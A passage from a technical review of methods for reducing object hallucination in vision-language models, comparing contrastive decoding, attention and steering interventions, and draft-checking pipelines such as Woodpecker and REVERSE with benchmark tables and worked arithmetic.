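|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | about 30 | about 355 |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | about 115 | about 225 |
| GQA adversarial, greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | about 345 | about 225 |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | about 530 | about 130 |

VCD made the model say "yes" more often. This raised accuracy on the COCO set, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and lowered it on the GQA set, where it already said "yes" too often. VCD is supposed to prevent the model from reporting absent objects, but it increased the number of these hallucinations on both sets, nearly fourfold on the COCO set, where accuracy improved.

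Leng and colleagues' own results show the same pattern. On one adversarial set, LLaVA-1.5's recall rose from 79.2% to 88.8% while its precision fell from 73.2% to 70.8%. If that set also has 3,000 questions, false reports would have risen from about 435 to about 550.

Yin and colleagues explain the shift by looking at the second run alone. With the distorted COCO images, the model answered "yes" only 28.2% of the time, so the noise mostly made it miss objects rather than invent them. Subtracting a run that leans towards "no" pushes the result towards "yes". If noise lowers the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 1.5 on every question, VCD with α = 1 raises that relative score by 1.5, whether or not the object is there.

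To test this explanation, they built two sham methods that favour "yes" and make no attempt to detect hallucinations. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the three COCO sets:

| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
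| VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| SID | 87.9% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

The second sham beat VCD in all nine comparisons across three models and three sets. A gain on POPE is therefore not evidence of better grounding, though VCD could still reach a similar score through a different mechanism from the sham's.

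VCD does not always make a model say "yes" more often. When Tong and colleagues ran it on LLaVA-1.5, recall on the random COCO set fell from 72.6% to 67.9% and precision rose, so the model said "yes" less often. Accuracy fell by about a point. Whether VCD raises or lowers the number of "yes" answers seems to depend on settings that differ between papers.

### How the plausibility rule imitates greedy decoding

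Many papers on contrastive decoding compare their methods with ordinary sampling. Sampling is a poor baseline for yes/no questions because it sometimes picks the answer to which the model assigns a lower probability.

In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 is asked about a cell phone that is not in the image. It gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would produce "yes" about one time in eleven. With β = 0.1, the plausibility rule discards every token with a probability below 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%, which removes "yes". The model then always answers "no", as it would under greedy decoding.

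In general, for two possible answers, the rule discards the less likely one if its probability *p* satisfies

$$p < \beta(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{\beta}{1+\beta} \approx 9.1\%$$

Sampling therefore becomes greedy decoding on every question where the model is at least 91% sure.

Yin and colleagues measured the rule's effect by adding it to ordinary sampling, without a second image. Across three models and three sets of GQA questions, the rule raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while full VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 points. They write that the rule adds about 2.5 points and accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but in their table it accounts for between half and nine tenths of VCD's gain, depending on the model and the questions.

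Later papers still use weak baselines. For LLaVA-1.5 on the random COCO questions, Tong and colleagues report that LayerCD raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.8% when answers were sampled. *SDCD* (2026), which presents another contrastive method, reports a rise from 82.9% to 85.9%. Both improved scores are lower than the 87.1% that Yin and colleagues got from greedy decoding alone. Differences in prompts and software may explain part of the gap, but neither result shows an advantage over switching off sampling.

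### The same controls on free captions

POPE answers are a single word, so contrastive decoding might still help with captions. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested this on 500 COCO photographs with three models. The table shows the share of captions with an invented object, as CHAIR counts them:

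| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the plausibility rule only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate on every model. The rule alone beat VCD on all three models and SID on two. With 500 captions, differences of a point or two mean little, but the contrastive methods show no sign of an advantage.

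VCD and SID sampled their tokens in this test, which might have hidden a benefit. Yin and colleagues had already run the comparison with greedy decoding for both the methods and the baseline. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID.

Bendre and colleagues also tested whether VCD's correction depends on the error it is meant to fix. They compared 257 questions that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" with 3,453 that it correctly answered "yes". VCD is meant to push the wrong answers towards "no", but it pushed 96.5% of them further towards "yes". The size of the push barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones, with a score of 0.523, where 0.5 is chance.

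Adding one constant to the score of "yes" on every question worked better than any of the contrastive methods. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy on POPE's COCO questions, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.9% for SID, the best contrastive method. The researchers chose that constant using the same questions, so its accuracy is slightly overstated. But replacing VCD's corrections with a constant equal to their average also raised accuracy, from 85.0% to 86.5%, which means the part of the correction that varied with the image had made the answers worse.

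For captions, they replaced the corrections with random numbers of similar size and kept the plausibility rule. LLaVA-1.5 then mentioned an invented object in 51.4% of captions, compared with 57.2% under VCD.

The evidence against SID is weaker. Its correction separated wrong "yes" answers from right ones with a score of 0.691. Bendre and colleagues dismiss this because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the correction, but only 7% of the "yes" answers were wrong, and the percentage would be small for any event that rare. SID also raised 59% of the real objects and lowered 61% of the invented ones among the likely next words in LLaVA-1.5's captions, though it did not do this on the other two models. SID therefore seems to pick up some information about the image, but not enough to beat greedy decoding.

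Two other comparisons, both from papers presenting rival methods, are mixed. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) reports that VCD did worse than ordinary decoding on POPE with LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found, in a small test with 120 samples, that VCD beat greedy decoding on colour and position with LLaVA-1.5 but did worse on both with MiniGPT-4.

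A developer whose system samples should therefore try greedy decoding first. Many interfaces allow this by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero. For Qwen2.5-VL, this would have the same effect as the switch from sampling to greedy decoding in the table, which by itself reduced the number of captions with invented objects by more than a quarter.

### Changing what the model attends to

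Raising the attention weights of the visual tokens might improve grounding. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (Fazli, Wei and Zhu, 2025) found some support for this in InstructBLIP, where words for invented objects tended to come later in a description, have lower probabilities and depend less on the image than words for real objects.

OPERA, a method from 2024, looks for a warning pattern in the attention weights, in which many new tokens draw heavily on one earlier token, such as a full stop. That token seems to act as a summary of the text so far, so the model may be continuing its own text instead of describing the picture. OPERA works with beam search, which keeps several partial captions and continues the most probable ones. OPERA lowers the scores of captions that show the pattern. If the pattern persists, it goes back to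 the summary token and chooses a different continuation.

Going back to earlier words matters because a wrong object is hard to correct once it is in the text. Huang notes that changing only the later words may produce a fluent sentence about the wrong subject.

PAI ("Paying More Attention to Image"), also from 2024, intervenes at every step. For each visual token, it changes the raw attention score *s*, before the softmax that turns scores into weights:

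$$s' = s + \alpha|s|$$

With α = 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 3 and a score of −1 becomes −0.5, so every visual token gets more attention relative to the text. PAI also subtracts the logits from a run without the image, much as contrastive decoding does.

Fazli and colleagues instead strengthen the image only when the model seems unsure. If the most probable next token has a probability *p* below a threshold, their method multiplies the attention scores of the visual tokens by

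$$\lambda = \lambda_{\min}\,p + \lambda_{\max}(1-p)$$

With a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 2, a probability of 0.4 gives a factor of 1.6. Multiplying a negative score by this factor makes it more negative, which reduces that token's weight. PAI avoids this by using the absolute value.

More attention to the image does not guarantee that the image has more influence on the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* that the effect also depends on what the visual tokens contribute. A large attention weight on patches of grass may add nothing to the choice between "dog" and "frisbee", and the contributions of different patches may cancel out. The image's share of attention can also rise just because the scores of the text tokens fall.

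Their method, causal route gating (CRG), estimates the influence directly. A layer has many attention heads, units that each combine information from the other tokens in their own way. For every new token, CRG does the following:

1. It splits each head's output into a part from the visual tokens and a part from the text tokens.
2. It uses one gradient calculation to estimate how much each part raises or lowers the log-probability of the current token.
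3. It selects heads in which the two parts pull in opposite directions and the text part is strongest relative to the visual part.
4. It scales down the text part of those heads and leaves the visual part alone.

Suppose the current token is "frisbee", and in one head the visual part contributes −0.8 and the text part +1.2, for a total of 0.4 in favor of the word. If CRG multiplies the text part by 0.25, the total becomes 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which counts against the word.

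### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the model's internal values without looking at individual attention weights. To estimate a direction, a developer can take pairs of captions for the same images, one faithful and one with invented objects, and record the model's internal vectors at one layer. The direction is the difference between the two averages, and the developer adds a multiple of it whenever the model runs:

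$$u = \bar h_{\text{faithful}} - \bar h_{\text{invented}}, \qquad h' = h + \lambda u$$

With vectors of only two numbers, the averages might be (1.0, 0.4) for faithful captions and (0.2, 0.6) for the others. The direction is then (0.8, −0.2). With λ = 0.5, steering adds (0.4, −0.1) to each vector it edits.

The direction captures every consistent difference between the two groups. If the faithful captions are also shorter, steering along the direction will also shorten the model's captions. The developer can reduce this problem by matching the pairs for length and style.

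Huang warns that internal values which predict whether a statement is true may accompany an error without causing it, so they are only candidates for intervention. He suggests testing them with paraphrases and with matched statements whose labels are reversed. For images, a developer could check that the same direction suppresses "ball" when the image shows no ball but not when it shows one.

Estimating the direction does not settle how to use it. The developer must still choose the layers, the strength and the token positions, which may be those of the prompt or those of the answer. Adding a fixed vector moves every edited token by the same amount, including tokens that were already right. An alternative is to remove only the part of each vector that lies along an unwanted direction *û* of length 1:

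$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat u)\,\hat u$$

A vector with nothing in that direction then stays unchanged.

VTI, a steering method for vision-language models, is based on the idea that small changes to a picture should not change its features much. According to *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, 2026), VTI shifts the visual features along precomputed directions on every query. Nullu instead applies a projection to the model's weights in advance, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

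Changing one layer also alters the attention in later layers, and each changed word becomes input for the words after it. If the steering direction also helps the model count objects or name unusual ones, steering will affect those abilities too.

### Gains that greedy decoding does not explain

Cheng and colleagues compared several of these methods on detailed captions written by LLaVA-1.5-7B. Recall here is the share of labelled objects that the captions mention.

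| | Captions with an invented object | Share of mentions invented | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 52.8% | 15.9% | 77.3% | 93.4 |
| VCD | 51.6% | 14.9% | 77.2% | 101.9 |
| OPERA | 44.6% | 12.8% | 78.5% | 95.3 |
| PAI | 39.1% | 12.4% | 76.9% | 94.4 |
| VTI | 37.6% | 12.9% | 79.3% | 93.8 |
| CRG | 34.2% | 11.2% | 77.8% | 98.1 |

VCD again made little difference. The reductions from PAI, VTI and CRG are much larger than a switch to greedy decoding could explain, since Bendre and colleagues found a rate of 50.0% for this model with greedy decoding. The captions did not get shorter, and recall stayed about the same. On the older Qwen-VL-Chat, CRG reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 50.2% to 32.4%, while recall rose from 76.4% to 81.6%.

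It is less clear why CRG works. The theory behind it is that hallucinations typically occur when the image opposes a word and the text supports it. Treating only the heads where this happens lowered the rate to 34.7%. Treating only the opposite heads, where the image supports the word and the text opposes it, lowered it to 35.2%. The second treatment should make the current word more likely, so the theory doesn't easily explain how it would remove invented objects. Any moderate damping of text influence may have a similar effect, which a developer could test by damping the same number of randomly chosen heads.

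CRG's gains on POPE are less convincing. Cheng and colleagues report a rise from 83.3% to 90.3% on the random set for LLaVA-1.5, but their baseline is close to the 83.2% that Tong and colleagues got with sampling. Measured against Yin and colleagues' greedy result, the gain would be 3.2 points instead of 7.0. The sham that turns close calls into "yes" reached 89.6%. On the adversarial set, CRG's 84.4% is less than a point above both greedy decoding and that sham.

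A different method brings in a second model. Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. When at least two of the ten most probable next tokens name objects, their method, TTH, asks CLIP to score phrases such as "a photo of dog" and "a photo of frisbee". It rescales CLIP's scores to the range of the model's own logits for those words, then mixes the two:

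$$z' = H\,z_{\text{CLIP}} + (1-H)\,z$$

*H* is the entropy of the model's choice among the object words, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With logits of 2.2 for "frisbee" and 2.0 for "dog", the model is almost evenly split, so *H* is 0.99 and CLIP's scores almost entirely determine the choice. With logits of 5 and 1, *H* is only 0.13, and "frisbee" wins even if CLIP scores "dog" higher, so the method cannot correct a confident mistake. The rescaling also gives the word CLIP ranks highest the maximum score even when none of the candidates is in the picture.

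With LLaVA-1.5, TTH lowered the share of captions containing an invented object to 14.3%, from 19.5% with beam search, the matching baseline. In a second test, captions were checked for listed objects. The accuracy and precision imply that the captions mentioned about 65% of the listed objects present, up from 64%, so the gain doesn't seem to come from leaving objects out. Tamjidi and colleagues note that the method does not check attributes such as colour and helps little with yes/no questions.

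Both papers probably overstate their gains somewhat, because the settings appear to have been tuned on the test itself. The 88.4% accuracy that CRG reports on POPE's popular set equals the best result in a search over layer ranges on that set. TTH's 14.3% is likewise the best result in a search over the number of candidates. It came from using ten candidates, while using 50 gave 16.0%.

The caption results for CRG and TTH above come from older models. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* reports that its method, MGAP, reduced invented objects in captions from the newer Qwen3-VL-8B as well as from LLaVA-1.5. It compares MGAP with ordinary decoding and other published methods. Comparing MGAP with random edits of the same size would be a stricter test, because it would show whether the direction of the edit matters.

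### Access, speed and side effects

The table gives each method's running time relative to ordinary decoding. The figures come from Cheng and colleagues, Tamjidi and colleagues, and *CRoPS* (2026), which presents another contrastive method.

| Method | Access needed | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | A temperature setting | 1.0 |
| TTH | Logits, plus a separate CLIP model | 1.2 |
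| VCD | Logits from two runs | 2.0–2.6 |
| CRG | Internal values and gradients | 2.3 |
| SID | Attention weights and control of the visual tokens | 2.4 |
| OPERA | Attention weights and several partial captions | 7.1–9.1 |

OPERA also needed about 50% more graphics memory, while CRG needed almost no extra. TTH's speed was measured with greedy decoding, but its 14.3% error rate comes from beam search with three partial captions, so a buyer should not expect both at once.

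A hospital that rents a closed model can use only one of these methods, greedy decoding, and only if the interface has the setting. With an open model, it would need to tune the method for each new version. In CRG's search, the best layers were 8 to 19 for LLaVA-1.5 and 10 to 24 for Qwen-VL-Chat.

The methods can also damage abilities that have little to do with hallucination. Yin and colleagues measured this on MME, a broad benchmark that scores perception and reasoning separately. With greedy decoding, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's perception score from 1,475 to 1,390 and its reasoning score from 350 to 295. Cheng and colleagues report that CRG raised the combined score from 1,640 to 1,897. Much of that rise may again reflect a weak baseline, since the greedy scores without VCD from Yin and colleagues add up to 1,825, but CRG shows no sign of similar damage.

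Cheng and colleagues warn that CRG may make descriptions less detailed when the visual evidence is weak. They also don't expect it to correct errors when the image and the text both suggest the same wrong answer. For example, if a skin fold on a chest X-ray looks like the edge of a collapsed lung and the request mentions sudden chest pain, reducing the influence of the text will not remove the wrong finding, because the image still supports it.

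## Checking a draft answer against the image

A developer can check a model's draft without access to the model's weights or logits. Software splits the draft into claims, tests each one against the image and rewrites those that fail. The result depends on the checker, because a model checking its own draft may repeat its mistakes and a separate detector makes mistakes of its own.

### One caption through Woodpecker

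Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, built an early pipeline of this kind from existing models. Suppose a model has captioned the dog photograph "A dog with a red collar lies on the grass beside a ball." Woodpecker would handle the caption in five stages:

1. GPT-3.5, a language model that does not see the image, lists the main objects, such as the dog, the collar and the ball.
2. The program asks whether the image shows each object and how many there are. GPT-3.5 adds questions about attributes, such as "What colour is the collar?"
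3. An object detector, Grounding DINO, answers the questions about presence and number. BLIP-2, an older model that gives short answers about images, handles the rest.
4. The program turns the answers into statements, such as "There is 1 dog", "There is no ball" and "The collar is blue". It also records the coordinates of a box around each object the detector found.
5. GPT-3.5 receives the caption and the statements and makes as few changes as possible: "A dog with a blue collar lies on the grass." It adds the box coordinates after each object, so a reader can see where to look.

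Woodpecker checks only the objects the caption mentions, so it would not add the missing bench. It also instructs GPT-3.5 to leave out uncertain statements, so "There may be a ball nearby" would probably go unchecked. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a variant in which several models each write a caption. A language model then checks the captions with detectors and merges them, so an object missing from one caption can come from another.

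Yin, Fu and colleagues tested Woodpecker on four early models with a small version of POPE, which had 50 images and 300 questions. The table shows the adversarial set, with error counts worked out from the published percentages:

| | Accuracy | Absent objects reported, of 150 | Present objects missed, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73.3% → 80.7% | 57 → 24 | 23 → 34 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 55.0% → 82.3% | 47 → 23 | 88 → 30 |
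| mPLUG-Owl | 56.3% → 81.0% | 126 → 26 | 5 → 31 |
| Otter | 66.7% → 83.0% | 87 → 20 | 13 → 31 |

The four models' errors differed widely before the correction but were almost the same after it, so the final answers seem to come mostly from the detector. Three of the four models also missed more objects after the correction.

Woodpecker helped much less with positions than with counts and colours. On the MME benchmark, where each category is scored out of 200, LLaVA's score rose from 95 to 160 for counting and from 78 to 155 for colour, but only from 53 to 55 for position. Yin, Fu and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 judges positions poorly and that GPT-3.5 cannot work them out from coordinates. The pipeline might therefore fail to correct a false statement such as "The dog is lying on the bench".

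### When the detector is wrong

GPT-3.5 can't catch the detector's errors because it isn't given the image. If the detector misses the collar, GPT-3.5 deletes a correct detail. If the detector mistakes a white stone for a ball, the ball stays in the caption, with a bounding box that seems to confirm it. If the detector wrongly counts two dogs, GPT-3.5 writes "two dogs", because its instructions require the number to match the detector's.

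A check therefore both corrects and introduces errors. Suppose a share *e* of the draft's claims are wrong, and the check corrects a share *c* of the wrong claims but spoils a share *d* of the right ones. The new error rate is

$$e' = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,d$$

which is an improvement only if

$$e > \frac{d}{c+d}$$

Here is an invented check that corrects 60% of wrong claims and spoils 5% of right ones, applied to 1,000 claims from each of two models:

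| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before | 200 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 120 | 30 |
| Errors introduced | 40 | 48 |
| Wrong after | 120 | 68 |

The same check helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one. It breaks even when 7.7% of the draft's claims are wrong.

Later results for Woodpecker fit this pattern. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tested it on two newer models in *Generate, but Verify*, which presents a rival method. With Woodpecker, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 45.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 52.0% to 51.0% for LLaVA-MORE, a version with a newer language model. On the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, each model gave four or five more hallucinated answers with Woodpecker than without it.

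An old checker can do more harm than good when the main model improves. In the original study, the corrected models scored between 528 and 572 on the four MME categories that test for hallucination. Wu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 scores 648 without correction. A developer who upgrades the main model should therefore test the checker again, and may need a better detector to keep it useful.

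### REVERSE: going back over doubtful phrases

Wu and colleagues' method, REVERSE, trains one model to check its answer as it writes. The model learns to end each important phrase with one of two hidden markers, "supported" or "doubtful".

The training data started with the 665,000 examples used to train LLaVA-1.5, whose answers were treated as correct. A program then made wrong versions of these answers, using simple rules to change yes/no answers and numbers, and GPT-4o mini to replace other phrases, for example "a red plastic cup" with "a green glass bottle". This produced 1.3 million examples containing 6.8 million question-answer pairs, of which 3.8 million had correct answers and 2.9 million had wrong ones.

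Each wrong answer ends at the "doubtful" marker, because the rest of the sentence may no longer make sense. The training loss leaves out the words of the wrong phrase, so the model learns to mark "a green glass bottle" as doubtful without learning to write that phrase.

When the trained model answers a question, the program watches the probability of the "doubtful" marker:

1. If the probability stays below a threshold τ, the model carries on.
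2. If it goes above τ, the program deletes the text back to the last supported phrase. The model tries again with more random sampling and a hint that lists the rejected phrases.
3. After ten failed attempts, the program goes back to the last punctuation mark instead.
4. After 50 attempts in total, it returns the text with a warning that it found a hallucination and could not correct it.

The threshold is very low, at 0.003 for the LLaVA models, because the marker's probability usually stays small even after an error. Suppose a photograph shows a bench but no ball, and the marker's probability is 0.001 after "a bench" and 0.008 after "a ball". A threshold of 0.003 rejects only the ball, while a threshold of 0.0003 also rejects the bench.

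The published results show the same effect:

| | Captions with an invented object (COCO) | Descriptions with a hallucination (AMBER) | Objects covered (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| with REVERSE, τ = 0.003 | 37.0% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| with REVERSE, τ = 0.0003 | 13.6% | 10.2% | 26.9% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 52.0% | 36.6% | 53.1% |
| with REVERSE, τ = 0.003 | 42.4% | 35.5% | 54.8% |
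| with REVERSE, τ = 0.0003 | 25.2% | 20.8% | 38.9% |

At a threshold of 0.003, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated less without covering fewer objects. The lower threshold removed most of the remaining hallucinations but also cut coverage almost in half. LLaVA-MORE's small improvement on AMBER at 0.003 is within the margin of error.

Nearly all of the drop in hallucinations came from going back and rewriting. The special training alone left LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER almost unchanged, at 36.3%, and adding the rewriting lowered it to 30.5%. Adding the hints then made little difference to hallucinations but raised coverage from 51.0% to 52.2%.

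REVERSE also made LLaVA-1.5 more cautious in answering questions. On HaloQuest, a set of difficult questions about images, the model's accuracy rose from 17.1% to 31.8% when the question had a false premise and from 10.7% to 26.9% when the image held too little information. Accuracy fell from 39.5% to 31.5% on questions that were answerable but visually hard. The gains may partly come from extra prompting, because whenever the model returned an empty answer, the program prompted it again with an instruction to point out a false premise or missing information. The other methods used only the benchmark's own prompts.

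There was no benefit on yes/no questions, where POPE's F1 stayed at 85.9%. With only two possible answers, the model has little to rewrite.

Wu and colleagues report that rewriting never turned a correct phrase into a hallucination in their sample of AMBER descriptions. That count leaves out correct phrases that rewriting removed, which show up in the coverage figures. The model was also trained on artificial errors, so it may be worse at spotting the errors it tends to make itself. If its encoder makes a white stone look like a ball, the model may well mark "a ball" as "supported".

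### Giving the model a detector's findings first

The detector can also run before the model answers. In *Visual Evidence Prompting Mitigates Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) list the detected objects in the prompt: "You can see 1 dog, 1 bench in the image. Is there a ball in the image?" A second small model can add relations between objects, such as "dog on grass".

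The model receives the list together with the image, so it can in principle reject a wrong entry, which GPT-3.5 could not do in Woodpecker. The list can also draw its attention to an object it would have missed. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so Li and colleagues could test it on closed models too. The table shows accuracy on POPE's adversarial set and the loss of speed in tokens per second:

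| | Without the list | With the list | Slower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.2% | 87.4% | 17% |
| GPT-4V | 82.2% | 86.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.4% | 87.3% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.4% | 87.5% | 14% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 87.9% | 90.7% | 11% |

The detector has only 60 million parameters, less than a hundredth of LLaVA's size, yet it improved every model in the table. All of these models are now old, and the strongest one gained least. The effect on captions was much smaller. Invented objects fell from 8.1% to 6.8% of all objects mentioned for LLaVA-1.5, but rose from 6.1% to 6.8% for Qwen-VL-Max.

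POPE suits this detector because its questions ask about the same 80 COCO classes the detector was trained on. But the gain carried over to object questions about images from another collection, where LLaVA-1.5 improved from 66.2% to 73.5%. An open-vocabulary detector, which can find objects outside a fixed list, raised accuracy on POPE by 4.4 points, compared with 7.2 for the COCO-trained detector.

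Li and colleagues then replaced each photograph with a random one but kept the list. LLaVA-1.6 dropped from 89.4% of answers correct to 69.3%. They conclude that the models combine the list with the image. But LLaVA-1.5 still answered 80.4% correctly, about as many as with the right photograph and no list, so errors in the list matter.

The list was wrong for 6.27% of the questions, which would be 188 of POPE's 3,000:

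| LLaVA-1.5's answer without the list | Right with the wrong list | Wrong with the wrong list |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 44 |
| Wrong | 6 | 83 |

Wrong lists therefore caused errors in 44 of the 99 answers that the model had got right by itself. Overall, accuracy rose by 7.2 points, a net gain of 216 correct answers, so the method must have corrected at least 260 errors to offset those 44. It corrected at most about six errors for each one it introduced.

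In 58% of the remaining errors, the list was correct but the model's answer did not follow it. The model's initial confidence was higher in these wrong answers (0.83) than in the ones it later corrected (0.66). Another 29% of the remaining errors were due to wrong labels in POPE.

### Cropping and enlarging

Enlarging part of the image can also provide new information for a check, because it spreads small details over more visual tokens. A model with a cropping tool writes the coordinates of a region, and the software cuts that region from the original file and returns it as a new image.

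Sanogo and Ardiccioni choose the regions automatically. Their program gives each draft an uncertainty score based on token entropy (30%), how widely attention is spread (25%), disagreement among repeated answers (25%) and hedging words such as "possibly" (20%). If the score is above 0.3, the program takes two crops from areas that received little attention, enlarges them 1.5 and 2 times, and prompts the model with a narrow question about each, such as "Is there a fork visible in this region?" It then follows fixed rules to remove or soften any claim that the crops contradict. The process runs up to three times.

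With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on POPE's adversarial set rose from 75.9% to 80.6%. More than half the gain came in the first round. Without enlargement, accuracy reached only 78.1%, so the extra detail accounts for about half the gain. On MMHal-Bench, the share of hallucinated answers fell from 38.5% to 28.7%, a drop of about nine answers out of 96.

The evidence is weak, however, because it covers one model, which started with a strong bias towards "yes". Its share of "yes" answers fell from 68.2% to 56.4%. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that the model reported absent objects less often (about 385 times, down from 635) but missed more objects that were present (about 195, up from 90). The paper's F1 scores do not quite fit these counts. The study did not compare the method with simply making "yes" less likely, which can also raise accuracy on POPE.

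Enlarging the picture also cannot correct a misinterpretation. Sanogo and Ardiccioni give the example of a model that describes a walking person as running. A larger picture of the same pose may get the same description.

### Looking up outside documents

Retrieval finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. It can correct facts about something the model has already identified. In the example of the outdated nameplate, the model could read the name of the office, look it up in the current staff list and give the new director's name.

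Documents cannot show what a particular image contains, so Yin, Fu and colleagues consider retrieval unsuitable for checking claims about images and build their statements from the image instead. If a model mistakes a spaniel for a beagle, retrieval will return accurate facts about beagles. If a model identifies the breed correctly 90% of the time and the right document then gives the right fact 95% of the time, about 86% of the answers will be correct for the dog in the picture. Perfect documents would raise that to only 90%.

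A medical guideline can correct a model's advice on how soon to re-examine a lung nodule of a given size, but it cannot establish whether the X-ray shows a nodule. A retrieved copy of the patient's old report could even introduce an error. If it mentions an enlarged heart, the model may repeat the finding without checking the new X-ray. A developer can test for this by keeping the X-ray the same and changing the report.

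### Whether a second look adds information

A model that reviews its own draft uses the same visual tokens it used to write it, so it cannot recover a detail that the encoder lost. The review can help only when the visual tokens contain the answer and the draft failed to use it, for example because the model relied less on the image as a caption got longer.

Models seem to be poor at checking their own draft answers. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) tested VLMs trained with reinforcement learning and compared two ways to choose among several sampled answers. Taking the most common answer helped more than having the model judge the answers and taking the one it rated highest. There was also no measurable gain when a model interrupted its reasoning to correct itself.

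*ESC* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can correct errors someone shows them but struggle with their own, which may explain part of the difficulty. *SVSR* (2026) notes that prompting a model to check itself is often not the best approach, and trains the ability with reinforcement learning instead.

Li and colleagues' tests of different prompts offer a useful comparison between more reasoning and new evidence. All the figures are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same POPE questions:

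| Added to the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.2% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 78.2% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 83.1% |
| The detector's list | 87.4% |
| The list and "Let's think step by step." | 89.6% |

The detector's list added 7.2 points, while step-by-step reasoning over the same image added 2.9. The irrelevant sentence did not help, so the gain from the list does not come from a longer prompt. Reasoning differs somewhat from reviewing a draft, but the comparison suggests that an independent source helps more than further reasoning about the same image.

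A checker is independent only if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the draft. If a draft contains 100 errors, an independent checker might miss 20, while one that shares the model's image encoder might miss 70, even if both do equally well on other models' errors. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP as its image encoder, and Li and colleagues found that CLIP gave higher image-match scores to objects LLaVA hallucinated than to objects it did not hallucinate. CLIP would therefore be a poor choice for checking LLaVA's drafts.

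A fair test of a checker counts the errors it corrects, the errors it introduces, and the correct details it removes. It should also compare the checker with the original model reviewing the draft in the same number of extra steps. Otherwise, the checker may get credit for an improvement that a second attempt would have produced anyway.

### Cost and delay

| Method | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
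| Woodpecker | A language model, a detector and a question-answering model | Three language-model calls per draft, plus the detector and one question per attribute |
| REVERSE | Training, then rewriting | 24 hours of training on eight A100s for LLaVA-1.5-7B; up to 50 rewriting attempts per answer |
| Visual evidence prompting | One or two small models | 4–21% fewer tokens per second |
| Automatic cropping | Repeated answers and questions about crops | About 8 seconds per answer instead of 3 |

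REVERSE backtracked at least once in 63% of the AMBER descriptions, so the delay it adds varies from one answer to the next. Wu and colleagues consider the extra computation manageable because the program can reuse its calculations for the text it keeps.

For a hospital that processes 10,000 images a month, five extra seconds per image would add about 14 hours of computing. That is manageable if the reports can wait, but a doctor at the screen would notice the delay each time.

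A suitable detector may cost more than the computing. The studies in the table tested their methods mainly on everyday photographs, and a detector trained on COCO has no class for breathing tubes or fluid beside a lung. The hospital would need specialist detectors for the findings it wants to check. It would also need X-rays labelled by radiologists to measure how many errors the check corrects and how many correct findings it makes wrong.

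## Using confidence to decide which answers go to a person

Some errors will get past any check on the draft, so a developer also has to decide which answers a person should review. The usual method is to give each answer a confidence score, send out those above a threshold, and pass the rest to a reviewer. This helps only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

### Counting the errors that go out

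Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong when it has to answer them all. With a confidence threshold, it answers 800, gets 40 of those wrong, and passes the other 200 to a person.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, the share of questions answered | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong | 40 / 800 | 5% |
| Errors per question asked | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
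| Cases for reviewers | 1,000 − 800 | 200 |

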